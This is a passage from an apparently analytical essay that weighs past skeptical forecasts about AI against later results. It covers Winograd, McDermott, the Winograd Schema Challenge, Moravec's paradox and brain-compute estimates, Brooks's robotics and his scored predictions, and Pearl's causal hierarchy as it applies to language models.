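*Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986) gives the example of a person who asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true but useless to someone who is thirsty, though it might help someone worried about damp. Which answer is right depends on the purpose of the question and on a shared background that people rarely put into words. A programmer has to decide in advance which objects and properties matter. The program cannot detect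 when something else begins to matter, and adding more facts only changes where it fails.

Winograd and Flores also argued that speaking means taking on commitments, as a person does when making a promise, and that a computer cannot commit itself to anything. This argument is about what understanding is, so a program could answer every question well without refuting it. Their argument about background is a doubt about one method, in which people write explicit descriptions of the world beforehand. In *Thinking Machines* (1991), Winograd blamed AI's difficulties on the philosophy behind it rather than on its hardware or logic, and compared the intelligence it could produce to that of a bureaucracy.

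strategy+business' *Siri Who Is Terry Winograd* summarizes his conclusion as being that computers alone could not possess true intelligence. His statements to Vendelø in 2000 were more limited. He believed that thinking is a purely mechanical process, and he saw no kind of intelligence that would stay out of reach forever. He rejected the idea that thinking about a dog means activating a computer-like symbol for "dog". He expected the missing science to come from biology, after perhaps 10, 20 or 50 more years of research, and not from further development of computers.

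In the same interview, Winograd described an argument from his student days about whether a computer needed full logical understanding to recognize speech. It seemed to, because many phrases sound alike and can be told apart only by their meaning. By 2000, dictation programs were up to 90 percent accurate using statistics and no logical understanding. He expected computing power to make more tasks possible in this way, without any new insight into how people do them. That forecast has held up much better than the one about biology.

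### McDermott, who stayed

Drew McDermott made some of the sharpest criticisms of the same methods and went on working in AI. In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), he mocked colleagues who named part of a program UNDERSTAND or GOAL and then took the name as evidence that the program understood or had goals. Such names misled programmers much as ELIZA had misled its users. He suggested that they call the part G0034 instead and see whether they could still convince themselves that the program understood anything.

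In "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987), McDermott assessed a project he had worked on himself, to write common sense as statements in formal logic and let a computer deduce what follows. He concluded that it had made little progress because most everyday thinking is not deduction. People jump to likely conclusions and take them back if necessary.

McDermott and Steve Hanks had found a simple case that defeated the logics researchers had designed for common-sense reasoning. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a person. Anyone would conclude that the person dies, because loaded guns normally stay loaded. The logics included a rule that things normally stay as they are. But living people also normally stay alive, so the rule fit equally well with a story in which the gun became unloaded during the wait and the victim survived. Researchers later found repairs for this example, but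 logic never became the main way of giving computers common sense. McDermott was right to doubt the method, which he knew well, but he did not conclude that computers could never reason about such things.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In his doctoral work, Winograd had used the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" means the councilmen here, but it means the demonstrators if "feared" is replaced with "advocated". In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed using such pairs, which he called Winograd schemas, to test whether a machine had common sense. He, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern described the test more fully in 2012.

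The best-known schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", where "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" refers to the suitcase. Using pairs rules out many simple tricks. A program that always chooses the nearest noun gets one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong, so it scores 50 percent. The rules also excluded sentences that a program could resolve through word associations. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" breaks this rule because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

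Machines did badly at first. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that six systems entered the only contest, held in 2016, and that the best scored 58 percent on sixty related pronoun problems. In 2018 a system scored 57.1 percent on the original collection of 285 sentences, the first result better than chance, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). Scores rose with large language models. One way to use such a model is to replace "it" with "the trophy", then with "the suitcase", and see which sentence the model assigns the higher probability. On a standard set of 273 sentences, the best score reached 72.5 percent in May 2019 and 90.1 percent that November, compared with about 95 percent for people.

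Kocijan's co-authors include Davis and Morgenstern, two of the three people who devised the challenge. They accept that machines have largely overcome it, but think this revealed a fault in the test. They had assumed that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, machines would have to as well. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had warned Davis in a 2011 email that engineers would find clever brute-force techniques for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues think he was right. They found little evidence that language models could consistently reason with common sense.

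They also cite three explanations for the high scores: lenient scoring, flaws in the sentences, and training text that gave away some of the answers. These explain only part of the result. Other researchers found that 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved by word association. Even if the system that scored 90.1 percent got all of those right, it must still have solved 209 of the other 236, or 89 percent. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 88.3 percent in 2020 without special training on schemas. The company found that 45 percent of the test sentences might have overlapped with GPT-3's training text, but the model scored only 2.6 percent lower on the rest.

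Kocijan and colleagues suggested that better tests would be answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions. Language models now routinely do both, though they still make mistakes.

### Translation and conversation today

Current language models also interpret the "pen" that holds John's toy box as a playpen. That proves little by itself, since Bar-Hillel's sentence is famous and has surely appeared in their training text. Translations of new texts are better evidence. In a 2020 paper in *Nature Communications*, Martin Popel and colleagues found that their system preserved meaning better than a professional agency when translating English news stories into Czech, although readers found the human translations more fluent. At the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation, where professional annotators score systems on new material, the general-purpose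 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first in nine of eleven language pairs. The organizers made the 2025 texts harder and titled their report "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets".

Bar-Hillel was therefore wrong that fully automatic translation would never match the average professional, at least for news and other common kinds of text in widely used languages. Machines remain much weaker in languages with little digital text, and publishers still pay people to translate novels and to check contracts. Bar-Hillel also warned that if a system was always fluent but right only about 95 percent of the time, a reader would have few clues to which sentences were wrong, and that warning still applies.

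The universal encyclopedia came from statistical methods, where Bar-Hillel least expected it. Nobody had to enter facts such as the size of a playpen by hand. A network that predicts the next word in hundreds of billions of words does better if its weights reflect which things fit inside which others, so training pushes the weights toward reflecting this. The method also resembles Weaver's idea of looking at more and more words on either side of a word. Researchers still dispute whether text alone can supply enough knowledge of the physical world, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks it cannot.

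Programs have improved just as much at conversation. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists in San Diego, had people chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then decide which was which. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular kind of person, the questioners took it for the human 73 percent of the time, far above the 30 percent Turing predicted. They took ELIZA for the human 23 percent of the time and GPT-4o, a far more capable program, just 21 percent of the time without such instructions, so the results depend heavily on whether a program sounds like a person.

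### Whether good answers amount to understanding

Some specialists accept that a machine's answers are good but deny that it understands them. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, which they define as a relation between words and something outside language. They imagined a very clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can impersonate one of them. Then the other writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, and Bender and Koller thought it would be unable to give a useful reply.

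They made two claims. The first was that the octopus would give a poor answer, but language models trained on enough text have since given sensible advice about bears and sticks. The second was that even a good answer would not show that the octopus knew what a bear is. If "understanding" means the ability to answer new questions, explain the answers and act on them, it can be tested, and current models often pass. Someone who uses the word to mean a connection to things outside language, or the ability to make a commitment, as Winograd and Flores did, can accept every test result and still deny that the models understand. That position may be correct, but it gives a forecaster no reason to expect a machine to fail at translation or any other task that people can score.

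## Moravec and Brooks on seeing, moving and handling things

Bar-Hillel and Winograd doubted that computers could master language, which only people have. In the 1980s several roboticists pointed out that computers were even worse at things animals can do. One of them was Hans Moravec, who had worked on a robot cart at Stanford. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he wrote that it was fairly easy to get a computer to play checkers or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, but difficult or impossible to get it to see and move as well as a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

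### An explanation from evolution

Moravec's explanation was that evolution has been improving sight and movement for about a billion years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are extremely good at seeing, so it feels easy to them. They find arithmetic hard because they are bad at it, which means a machine needs little skill to beat them.

Some skills that evolved long ago are easy for computers. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that animals have been communicating for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, suggests that an old skill is hard for computers only if it also matters a great deal for survival and reproduction. Being good at communicating does little for an animal whose companions are bad at it. He also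 suggests that when people differ little in a skill, that is a rough sign that evolution has perfected it. The best mathematicians are many times more productive than typical ones, but nobody's metabolism is ten times more efficient than anyone else's. He therefore expected AI to automate much of mathematics and software engineering before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. Two years later, automation is happening in that order, although language models could already write useful code when he made the forecast.

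Evolution also can't have stored much knowledge directly in the brain, even over a billion years. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, while the brain has about 100 trillion synapses (connections between nerve cells), or more than 30,000 per base pair. Erdil concludes that evolution supplied a design and a way of learning, and that each child learns the rest. If so, engineers need to find a working design and learning method, which may take much less than a billion years.

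The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that there is a paradox to explain. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he objects that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. AI researchers seldom discuss the many tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright a picture is, or the many that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading an undeciphered script. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each of the four combinations of easy and hard for people and computers. Knowing that a task is hard for people then does not help predict whether it is hard for computers. But if researchers leave out the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task is hard for one and easy for the other, and the paradox appears to hold without exception.

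Narayanan also thinks Moravec misjudged reasoning. The programs Moravec admired worked in closed worlds with fixed rules, such as chess or a table of blocks, and failed outside them because they lacked common sense. Computer vision, once a standard example of the paradox, improved greatly around 2012, when researchers began training neural networks on graphics processors. Most of the ideas behind those networks were older than Moravec's book.

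The objection about sampling is right, so the paradox can't be used to predict how hard a new task will be. Still, early AI researchers expected vision to be easy and were wrong by decades. The breakthrough in vision fits another of Moravec's beliefs, that robots were failing mainly because their computers were too slow.

### Brains and computers as hardware

A nerve cell can send at most about 1,000 pulses a second. If someone recognizes a face in a third of a second, the longest chain of cells firing one after another can have only a few hundred links. Brains make up for this by doing an enormous number of things at once. A conventional computer has a very fast processor that fetches data through a narrow channel from a large, otherwise idle memory. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that this design had misled AI researchers into believing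 that thinking, like their computers, worked through long series of steps on stored symbols.

Hardware has since become somewhat more like a brain, in that the processors that train neural networks do hundreds of thousands of multiplications at once. The table compares a human brain with Nvidia's H100, a processor from 2022 that many AI companies have used. The figures for the brain's speed and memory are rough estimates, based on counting each firing of a synapse as about one arithmetic operation and each synapse as one byte.

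| | Human brain | One H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest rate of a single part | About 1,000 pulses a second | Nearly 2 billion steps a second |
| Parts | About 100 billion nerve cells and 100 trillion synapses | Circuits for a few hundred thousand multiplications at once |
| Operations per second | 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> | About 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Memory | About 100 trillion bytes | 80 billion bytes |
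| Power | About 20 watts | Up to 700 watts |

On these figures, a single processor already matches a brain in raw speed, but it would take more than a thousand processors to store as much as a brain does. The difference in power consumption matters most for a robot that has to carry its own battery. That difference also depends on the task, since a pocket calculator multiplies long numbers better than any brain and uses a tiny fraction of a watt.

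### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec made his best-known estimate of this kind in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He began with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood what it does and roboticists had written programs that did something similar. The retina reports edges and movement at about a million points in the image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each such report:

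1,000,000 points × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions a second

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by 100,000 and got 100 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain.

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per cubic centimeter as the retina, and that programmers could imitate all of it as efficiently as they imitate edge detection. Nobody knew whether either assumption was true. The estimate would also be a hundred times lower if it were scaled by the number of nerve cells instead of by volume. Moravec put that number at 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, a factor of only 1,000.

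Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He rated the machine at 3 trillion instructions a second when playing chess, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. But he had no separate evidence for that efficiency, so the comparison does little to confirm his estimate.

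Moravec had raised his estimate twice by then. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls starting in the 1970s with 1 trillion operations a second, then getting 10 trillion in the 1980s by scaling up from the retina by number of cells. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because cells in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. By his figures, even a hundredfold error in the estimate would shift his forecast by only about a decade, because the computing power that $1,000 could buy had been growing a thousandfold every 20 years, and lately every 10.

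Moravec thought the failures that made others pessimistic were weak evidence about what faster machines would do. From 1960 to 1990, he wrote, the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 million instructions a second. Computers became far cheaper in those years, but the savings went into giving more researchers their own machines. By his estimate, researchers had been trying to imitate a human being with a hundred-millionth of the necessary power. Many experienced colleagues thought human-level machines were centuries away. Moravec expected a home computer to have the necessary power before 2030. He expected machines to overtake people by about 2050 even in walking and hand-eye coordination, which he thought would be among the last skills where people kept their lead.

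Moravec's forecast of speed was good. A $1,600 graphics card sold in 2022 could do about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second. His forecast of memory was poor, at least for that card, which had 24 billion bytes rather than the roughly 100 trillion he thought a humanlike machine would need.

### Robots that did without a model of the world

Brooks had watched the same robots fail, and he thought they were badly designed as well as slow. In the late 1960s Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, sensed its surroundings, built a model of them, planned a route in it, and only then moved. Moravec's cart worked in a similar way. Both needed prepared surroundings where almost nothing changed, and both were extremely slow because they spent most of their computing time on perception and building the model. Even the sun's movement could make the cart fail, because the shadows shifted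 while it was still computing its position.

Brooks argued that a robot cannot get a complete internal model of the world and does not need one, because it can check the world directly by looking again. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) described robots made of many simple parts that ran at the same time, each connecting sensors directly to actions. One part might steer away from nearby objects while another headed for open space. No part held a map, but the robots got around ordinary offices without supervision.

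Brooks doubted a method and offered an alternative. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni agreed that AI should be tested in real surroundings but denied that these had to be physical. In *Intelligence without Robots*, he proposed using operating systems and databases, where experiments are cheaper and easier to repeat.

Both men were partly right. Brooks's approach suited simple robots very well. NASA's Sojourner rover used it on Mars in 1997, and iRobot, a company he co-founded, has sold tens of millions of robot vacuum cleaners. But today's driverless taxis rely on detailed maps and keep predicting where everything around them will go. Language models went further in Etzioni's direction, since they learned to converse without a body. Brooks has acknowledged this surprised him, as it did most researchers.

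### Whether models of life lack something

Ten years after the papers on robots, Brooks (2001) asked in the *Nature* article *The relationship between matter and life* why machines still seemed so much less alive than animals. He considered four explanations: researchers might have a few settings wrong, their models might be too simple, their computers might be too slow, or they might be missing something nobody had yet imagined.

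He illustrated the last with a simulation of falling balls written by someone who had never heard of mass. The balls would fall correctly, and the mistake would show only when they collided. The missing idea in biology might be an unknown ingredient of living things, but he was more interested in the possibility that it was a piece of mathematics. He suspected that scientists who had never heard of computation would have to invent the idea before they could explain what a working computer was doing.

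Brooks said the missing idea might let vision systems separate objects from their background, read facial expressions, tell living things from nonliving ones, and recognize objects in general. None at the time could do much of this. As an example of wrong settings, he wondered whether neural networks would work much better with five layers than with the usual three. He thought this unlikely, because somebody would have noticed by then.

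The network that began the breakthrough in vision in 2012 had eight layers of adjustable weights. It learned from over a million labeled photographs and ran on two graphics processors. Networks of this kind soon became good at everything on Brooks's list. They needed some new techniques but no new principle of life, so for these tasks the answer was mostly a mixture of the three explanations he found less interesting. Brooks had raised the fourth only as a possibility, and it may still be true of other things animals do.

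In the same article, Brooks made a more exact claim, that even a computer as powerful as a brain would not play the board game Go well by brute-force search alone. AlphaGo's win over one of the world's best players in 2016 did not contradict this, because DeepMind's program combined search with neural networks that had learned which moves looked promising.

### Touch, and what happens when a robot falls

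Companies are spending billions of dollars on humanoid robots that they hope will do almost any manual job. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks argues that the usual training won't teach them to use their hands skillfully. He has built humanoids since 1992, but he also sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he competes with humanoid companies for investors.

His main argument is about touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In an experiment by the Swedish physiologist Roland Johansson, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled, dropped a match, and took about four times as long. But Tesla and Figure, two of the best-known humanoid robot companies, had said they would train their robots on videos of people doing chores,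 which don't record what those people's hands felt. Other developers have a person operate the robot by remote control and train a network to copy the movements, but the operator feels little or nothing of what the robot touches.

Brooks expects the objection that networks have already mastered speech, pictures and text by learning from huge amounts of data. He replies that in each case engineers first put the data into a suitable form. They split sound into frequency bands, built networks that recognize a cat in the same way wherever it appears in the picture, and cut text into tokens. They could draw on long experience of recording and transmitting speech, pictures and writing, but nobody has comparable experience of recording touch.

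He also thinks developers are teaching robots the wrong thing. They usually train a network to choose a robot's next action directly from what the robot senses now, whereas people seem to follow a plan, such as finding the keys and then turning them the right way round, and use touch to adjust it as they go.

The match experiment shows that touch matters to someone who has always relied on it, but a machine that never had touch might learn to manage without it. One reader made this point in the comments, and another mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and holds a job. Brooks answered that the woman works as a law clerk, and that nobody without touch could reach into a bag and pick out the right object without looking. His answer is good for reaching into bags but weaker for tasks where the robot can see its hands. In 2018 OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn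 a block to any requested position using only cameras, and remarked that it had not needed touch sensors.

The argument about preparing data has weakened. Since 2020 researchers have trained vision networks with much less built-in knowledge of pictures, and with enough examples these match or beat older networks. A third reader asked whether robots might surprise everyone as language models had, since skeptics had also said that text was the wrong kind of data for learning language. The same reader pointed out that the main difficulty is collecting most of the data on handling things, whereas the text was already on the internet.

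Brooks's other argument is about safety. Most walking humanoids stay upright by using strong motors to correct each wobble, and if one falls, its stiff metal legs can swing out hard. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, weighs eight times as much (2 × 2 × 2), so its limbs carry eight times the energy at the same speed. If it topples over, the energy is about sixteen times as great, because its weight also falls twice as far. Small humanoids that seem harmless are therefore a poor guide to full-sized ones, and Brooks advises people to stay three meters away from full-sized ones. In the autumn of 2025, a commenter from Agility Robotics, which makes a walking robot, replied that the company could have one safe enough to work beside people in industry within 24 months.

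### The predictions of 1 January 2018

On 1 January 2018 Brooks, unlike most doubters, published a long list of dated predictions, and he has scored them in public every year since. In most, he predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, and in some he adds a year by which it will have happened. The table gives seven of them, with outcomes from his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks 2026) and his August 2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

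| Prediction | Date | Brooks's scoring |
|---|---|---|
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | No earlier than 2023, and by 2027 | Correct: large language models, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and does not fall into repeated patterns | In the lab no earlier than 2023, in use 2025 | Too optimistic |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere in at least part of a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | "Hemming and hawing": Waymo has offered something that looks like this since about 2024 |
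| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Correct, scored early in August 2026 |
| A robot that carries a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | In the lab no earlier than 2025, in use no earlier than 2028 | No plausible demonstration yet; second date scored early as correct |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | In the lab no earlier than 2026, on sale no earlier than 2030 | No lab demonstration by August 2026 |
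| Dexterous robot hands generally available | No earlier than 2030, and by 2040 | Still open; very slow progress |

In 2025 Brooks added the category "hemming and hawing" for things he expected much later that seem to have happened already but, in his view, have not. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, but its cars can request advice from remote staff, and it pays gig workers about $20 for tasks such as shutting a door that a passenger has left open. Brooks says that when companies promised driverless cars in 2018, everyone took this to mean cars that needed no such help.

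Waymo's driverless cars sometimes depend on human help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, they came to more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. They were supposed to treat these as stop signs, but so many of them sent requests for a person to confirm this that a backlog formed, and waiting cars blocked the streets.

Even so, an outside judge would probably have marked the 2032 prediction wrong. It specified a driverless taxi that picks people up and drops them off at places of their choosing, even in a restricted area, and did not mention remote advice. Brooks also judges his predictions by different standards. In August 2026 he decided to count taxis with remote helpers toward the prediction about 50 cities. This made that prediction harder to get right, but it still looked likely to be right because Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. By the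 same standard, the 2032 prediction was wrong by about eight years.

Other scores are debatable too. Counting large language models as the successor to deep learning is odd, because they are deep neural networks. Brooks scored his own prediction about the conversational agent strictly. ChatGPT had been able to remember things between conversations since 2024, and many judges would have given him at least partial credit.

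The wording of Brooks's predictions favors him more than the scoring does. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event happens before the given date, so it counts as correct even if the event happens fifty years late or never. Anyone could have had a nearly perfect record by writing "no earlier than 2019" beside every item. Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of US sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5 percent, so he was right, but he now calls the date wildly optimistic. He says the same about his dates for people on Mars, 2032 and 2036, and admits that he will probably be able to mark both as "not wrong".

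Most of the dates Brooks gave in 2018, though, were much later than the ones companies were giving. He has kept a list of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that executives made at around that time. Eighteen were due to come true by the end of 2025, and by his count none had. He chose the predictions himself and judged them by his strict definition of self-driving, but his forecasts were still a better guide to the next few years than the executives' were.

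### Taxis, homes and hands

Other evidence on taxis is less favorable to Brooks than his own scorecard is. By February 2026 Waymo was providing about 400,000 rides a week. That month it told a US senator that about 70 remote helpers were on duty at any time, for some 3,000 cars. That is less than two minutes of a helper's time per ride, far too little for people to be secretly driving the cars, but enough for them to help briefly on many trips. In a study with Waymo, the insurer Swiss Re found 92 percent fewer injury claims over 25 million driverless miles than human drivers would have been expected to cause.

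Waymo has also had serious lapses. It recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, and US safety investigators opened an inquiry the next month. According to Brooks, it also stopped using freeways for a time in May 2026 after several safety incidents. These are reasons to doubt how fast the service can spread, but machines now do most of a taxi driver's work in several large cities, years before Brooks expected it.

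Progress with robots in homes has been closer to what Brooks predicted. The company 1X began taking orders in October 2025 for a $20,000 household humanoid called Neo. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried it, a person in another room was controlling it, and the robot took five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher. In a contest organized by Stanford researchers that year, programs controlled a simulated robot as it attempted 50 household chores. The best entry earned 26 percent of the available points, with partial credit for unfinished chores. Robots have done better at narrower jobs. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a wheeled robot with simple two-fingered grippers that tidied kitchens and bedrooms that were new to it.

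Physical Intelligence has produced some of the best evidence against Brooks's doubts about robot hands. In his essay on dexterity, Brooks recommended a list of fifteen challenges by his colleague Benjie Holson, all things an eight-year-old can do, grouped into five events of increasing difficulty. Three months later the company reported that its robots had completed the hardest challenge in three of the events, including unlocking a lock with a key and washing a greasy pan. The robots had cameras but no sense of touch. About half of the attempts failed, the company had trained the robots on each task separately, and it judged the results itself. Still, Brooks had presented these tasks as examples of what such training would not achieve.

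Brooks has since predicted that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. The prediction could be hard to score because he has not said how dexterous robots would have to be to prove him wrong. Holson's list would make a fairer test if someone other than Brooks or a robot company ran it, in homes that were new to the robots.

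## Pearl's and van Rooij's proofs about learning from data

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, based his doubts on mathematics rather than on building robots, as Brooks had for decades. Pearl won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for his work on reasoning about probability and causes. Pearl (2018) argued in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that machines that learn only by finding patterns in data cannot reason about cause and effect, and so cannot be the basis of human-level AI.

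### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorted questions into three levels. The lowest is association, which concerns what seeing one thing reveals about another. Shop records show, for example, that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The second level is intervention, which concerns what would happen if somebody changed something, such as doubling the price of toothpaste. Old sales records cannot answer this by themselves. If toothpaste was once expensive for a reason such as a shortage, shoppers may have been reacting to the shortage as well as the price. The highest level is counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened if something had gone differently, such as whether someone's headache would have gone away if they had not taken aspirin.

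Pearl writes P(*y* | *x*) for the probability of *y* when someone observes *x*, and P(*y* | do(*x*)) for the probability of *y* when someone intervenes to set *x*. Two variables, *X* and *Y*, each either 0 or 1, are enough to show the difference. In model A, a coin toss determines *X*, and *Y* takes the value of *X*. In model B, a coin toss determines *Y*, and *X* takes the value of *Y*.

| | Model A: *Y* copies *X* | Model B: *X* copies *Y* |
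|---|---|---|
| How often both are 0 | 50% | 50% |
| How often both are 1 | 50% | 50% |
| How often they differ | Never | Never |
| Chance that *Y* is 1 when one sees that *X* is 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Chance that *Y* is 1 after someone sets *X* to 1 | 100% | 50% |

Someone who only watches will get the same data from both models, however long they watch. Setting *X* by hand changes *Y* in model A but not in model B. A barometer is like model B, because its needle drops before a storm but pushing the needle down does not cause one.

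Experiments, in turn, cannot settle every counterfactual. Suppose that in a drug trial, half the patients who take the drug survive, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may do nothing, or it may save everyone who would otherwise have died and kill everyone who would otherwise have survived. The trial would have the same result either way, but a patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it only in the second case.

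Pearl placed deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, at the level of association, alongside fitting a curve to points on a graph. He thought a better training goal would not help as long as the system was only optimizing some property of the observed data. He wrote that no learning machine then in operation could answer a question about an intervention it had not encountered before, such as what would happen if a government banned cigarettes.

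### The causal hierarchy theorem

The example with *X* and *Y* is typical. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2021) that for almost every causal model, there is another that produces the same observations but gives a different answer to at least one question about interventions. "Almost every" means that a model picked at random has zero probability of being an exception. They also proved that for almost every model, there is another that gives the same results for every experiment but a different answer to at least one counterfactual question. Ibeling and Icard reached a similar result in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), using a different mathematical definition of rarity.

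The theorem applies to people and statistical software as much as to neural networks. It also leaves a way out, which is to add an assumption about what causes what. Suppose a hospital has these records:

| Illness | Share of patients | Share who took the drug | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 50% | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Severe | 50% | 80% | 50% | 40% |

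Overall, 58 percent of the patients who took the drug recovered, compared with 72 percent of those who did not, so the drug looks harmful. But if the doctors gave it mostly to people who were already severely ill, that comparison is unfair. Pearl's formula for such cases works out the recovery rate at each level of severity and then averages the rates using the shares of all patients:

With the drug: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%

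Without it: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%

So the drug helps. Now suppose instead that the doctors gave out the drug at random and recorded severity afterward, and that the drug made many mild illnesses severe. Then the original comparison was right, and the drug lowers the recovery rate from 72 percent to 58 percent. The figures are the same in both cases, so to tell which is true, one has to know whether the severity came before the drug.

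### Text that reports experiments

Pearl wanted to give machines this kind of knowledge by building causal models into them. Language models instead picked up a great deal of it from text. A medical article may report that researchers gave aspirin to some people and a placebo to others, and that headaches went away sooner in the aspirin group. The network learns to predict this text like any other, but the text describes an intervention and its result.

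Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, put this idea in formal terms. They described causal models whose variables contain causal facts about other causal models, as the sentences of a medical article do. They conjectured that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, it is repeating facts of this kind from its training text, as a parrot would. In their experiments, the language models of the time were poor even at repeating such facts.

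Their conjecture explains how the theorem can be true even when language models answer causal questions correctly. It is less useful for predicting what the models will fail at, because people have written down very many causes and effects. Most people, too, know that smoking causes cancer only because they heard or read it.

Pearl accepted the point about text in a 2023 interview with *Amstat News*, the magazine of the American Statistical Association. He said he had not taken into account that the training text might contain causal information, which a program could cite without experiencing any of the underlying data. The theorem still holds, because it is about learners that have only observations.

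### Tests with the names removed

One way to test whether a language model can do more than recite is to ask it about causes that nobody has written about. In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 was right 97 percent of the time when asked which of two real quantities, such as altitude and temperature, causes the other. Textbooks answer many such questions. The same year, Zhijing Jin and colleagues tested 17 language models on questions that used letters instead of real quantities, and the models did little better than guessing. A simple question of this type says that A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other. If there are no hidden causes or coincidences, A and B must both cause C, because any other arrangement, such as C causing both of them, would make A and B correlated. Extra training on such questions helped, but the models did badly again when the researchers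 reworded the questions or changed the letters.

Reasoning models did much better on Jin's questions when Kacper Kadziolka and Saber Salehkaleybar tested ones from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. When the two researchers also split each problem into stages, scores were nearly three times as high as with conventional methods. That makes sense, because solving one of these problems means working through a list of possible arrangements and crossing out those that do not fit, which is hard to do for a model that has to answer at once.

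All these questions supply the evidence in advance. A language model in a harness that lets it act can also collect its own evidence. A coding agent that changes one line of a program and runs it again is doing an experiment, which produces interventional data. Pearl never denied that machines could learn this way. He wrote that children learn the effects of interventions by playing with things, and that planning programs learn them by acting.

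In 2025, Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues tested how well language models learn from experiments, using a task that psychologists devised for children. The model puts objects on a machine and tries to work out which of them make it light up. When any one of the special objects was enough, the models usually worked out the rule. When the machine needed two special objects at once, they often missed the rule, even with equally good evidence. Human adults make the same mistake. The models did better when the researchers had them list possible rules and eliminate those that didn't fit the evidence. These models, which newer ones have since replaced, could therefore learn from experiments, but they favored the familiar kind of explanation.

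### What a robust agent must have learned

Pearl also argued that a machine trained in one environment would not cope when conditions changed unless it had a causal model. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved something close to this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. If an agent's decisions stay close to the best possible across a large enough set of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The closer its decisions are to the best possible, the more accurate the model has to be.

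The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, used a similar method for agents that can pursue many goals, each requiring several steps. For example, someone could ask an agent to bet on whether a coin will land heads more than 10 times in 100 tosses, then more than 11 times, and so on. If the agent bets well and switches sides at about 70, it must in effect have estimated that the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time. Enough questions of this kind reveal what the agent expects each of its actions to do.

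These results support Pearl's view that a capable machine needs to know what causes what. They also undermine his conclusion that people would have to supply the causal model, because any training that makes an agent robust enough must also give it a causal model. Neither proof shows that today's agents are that robust, or how to train one that is.

### The learning problem in van Rooij's proof

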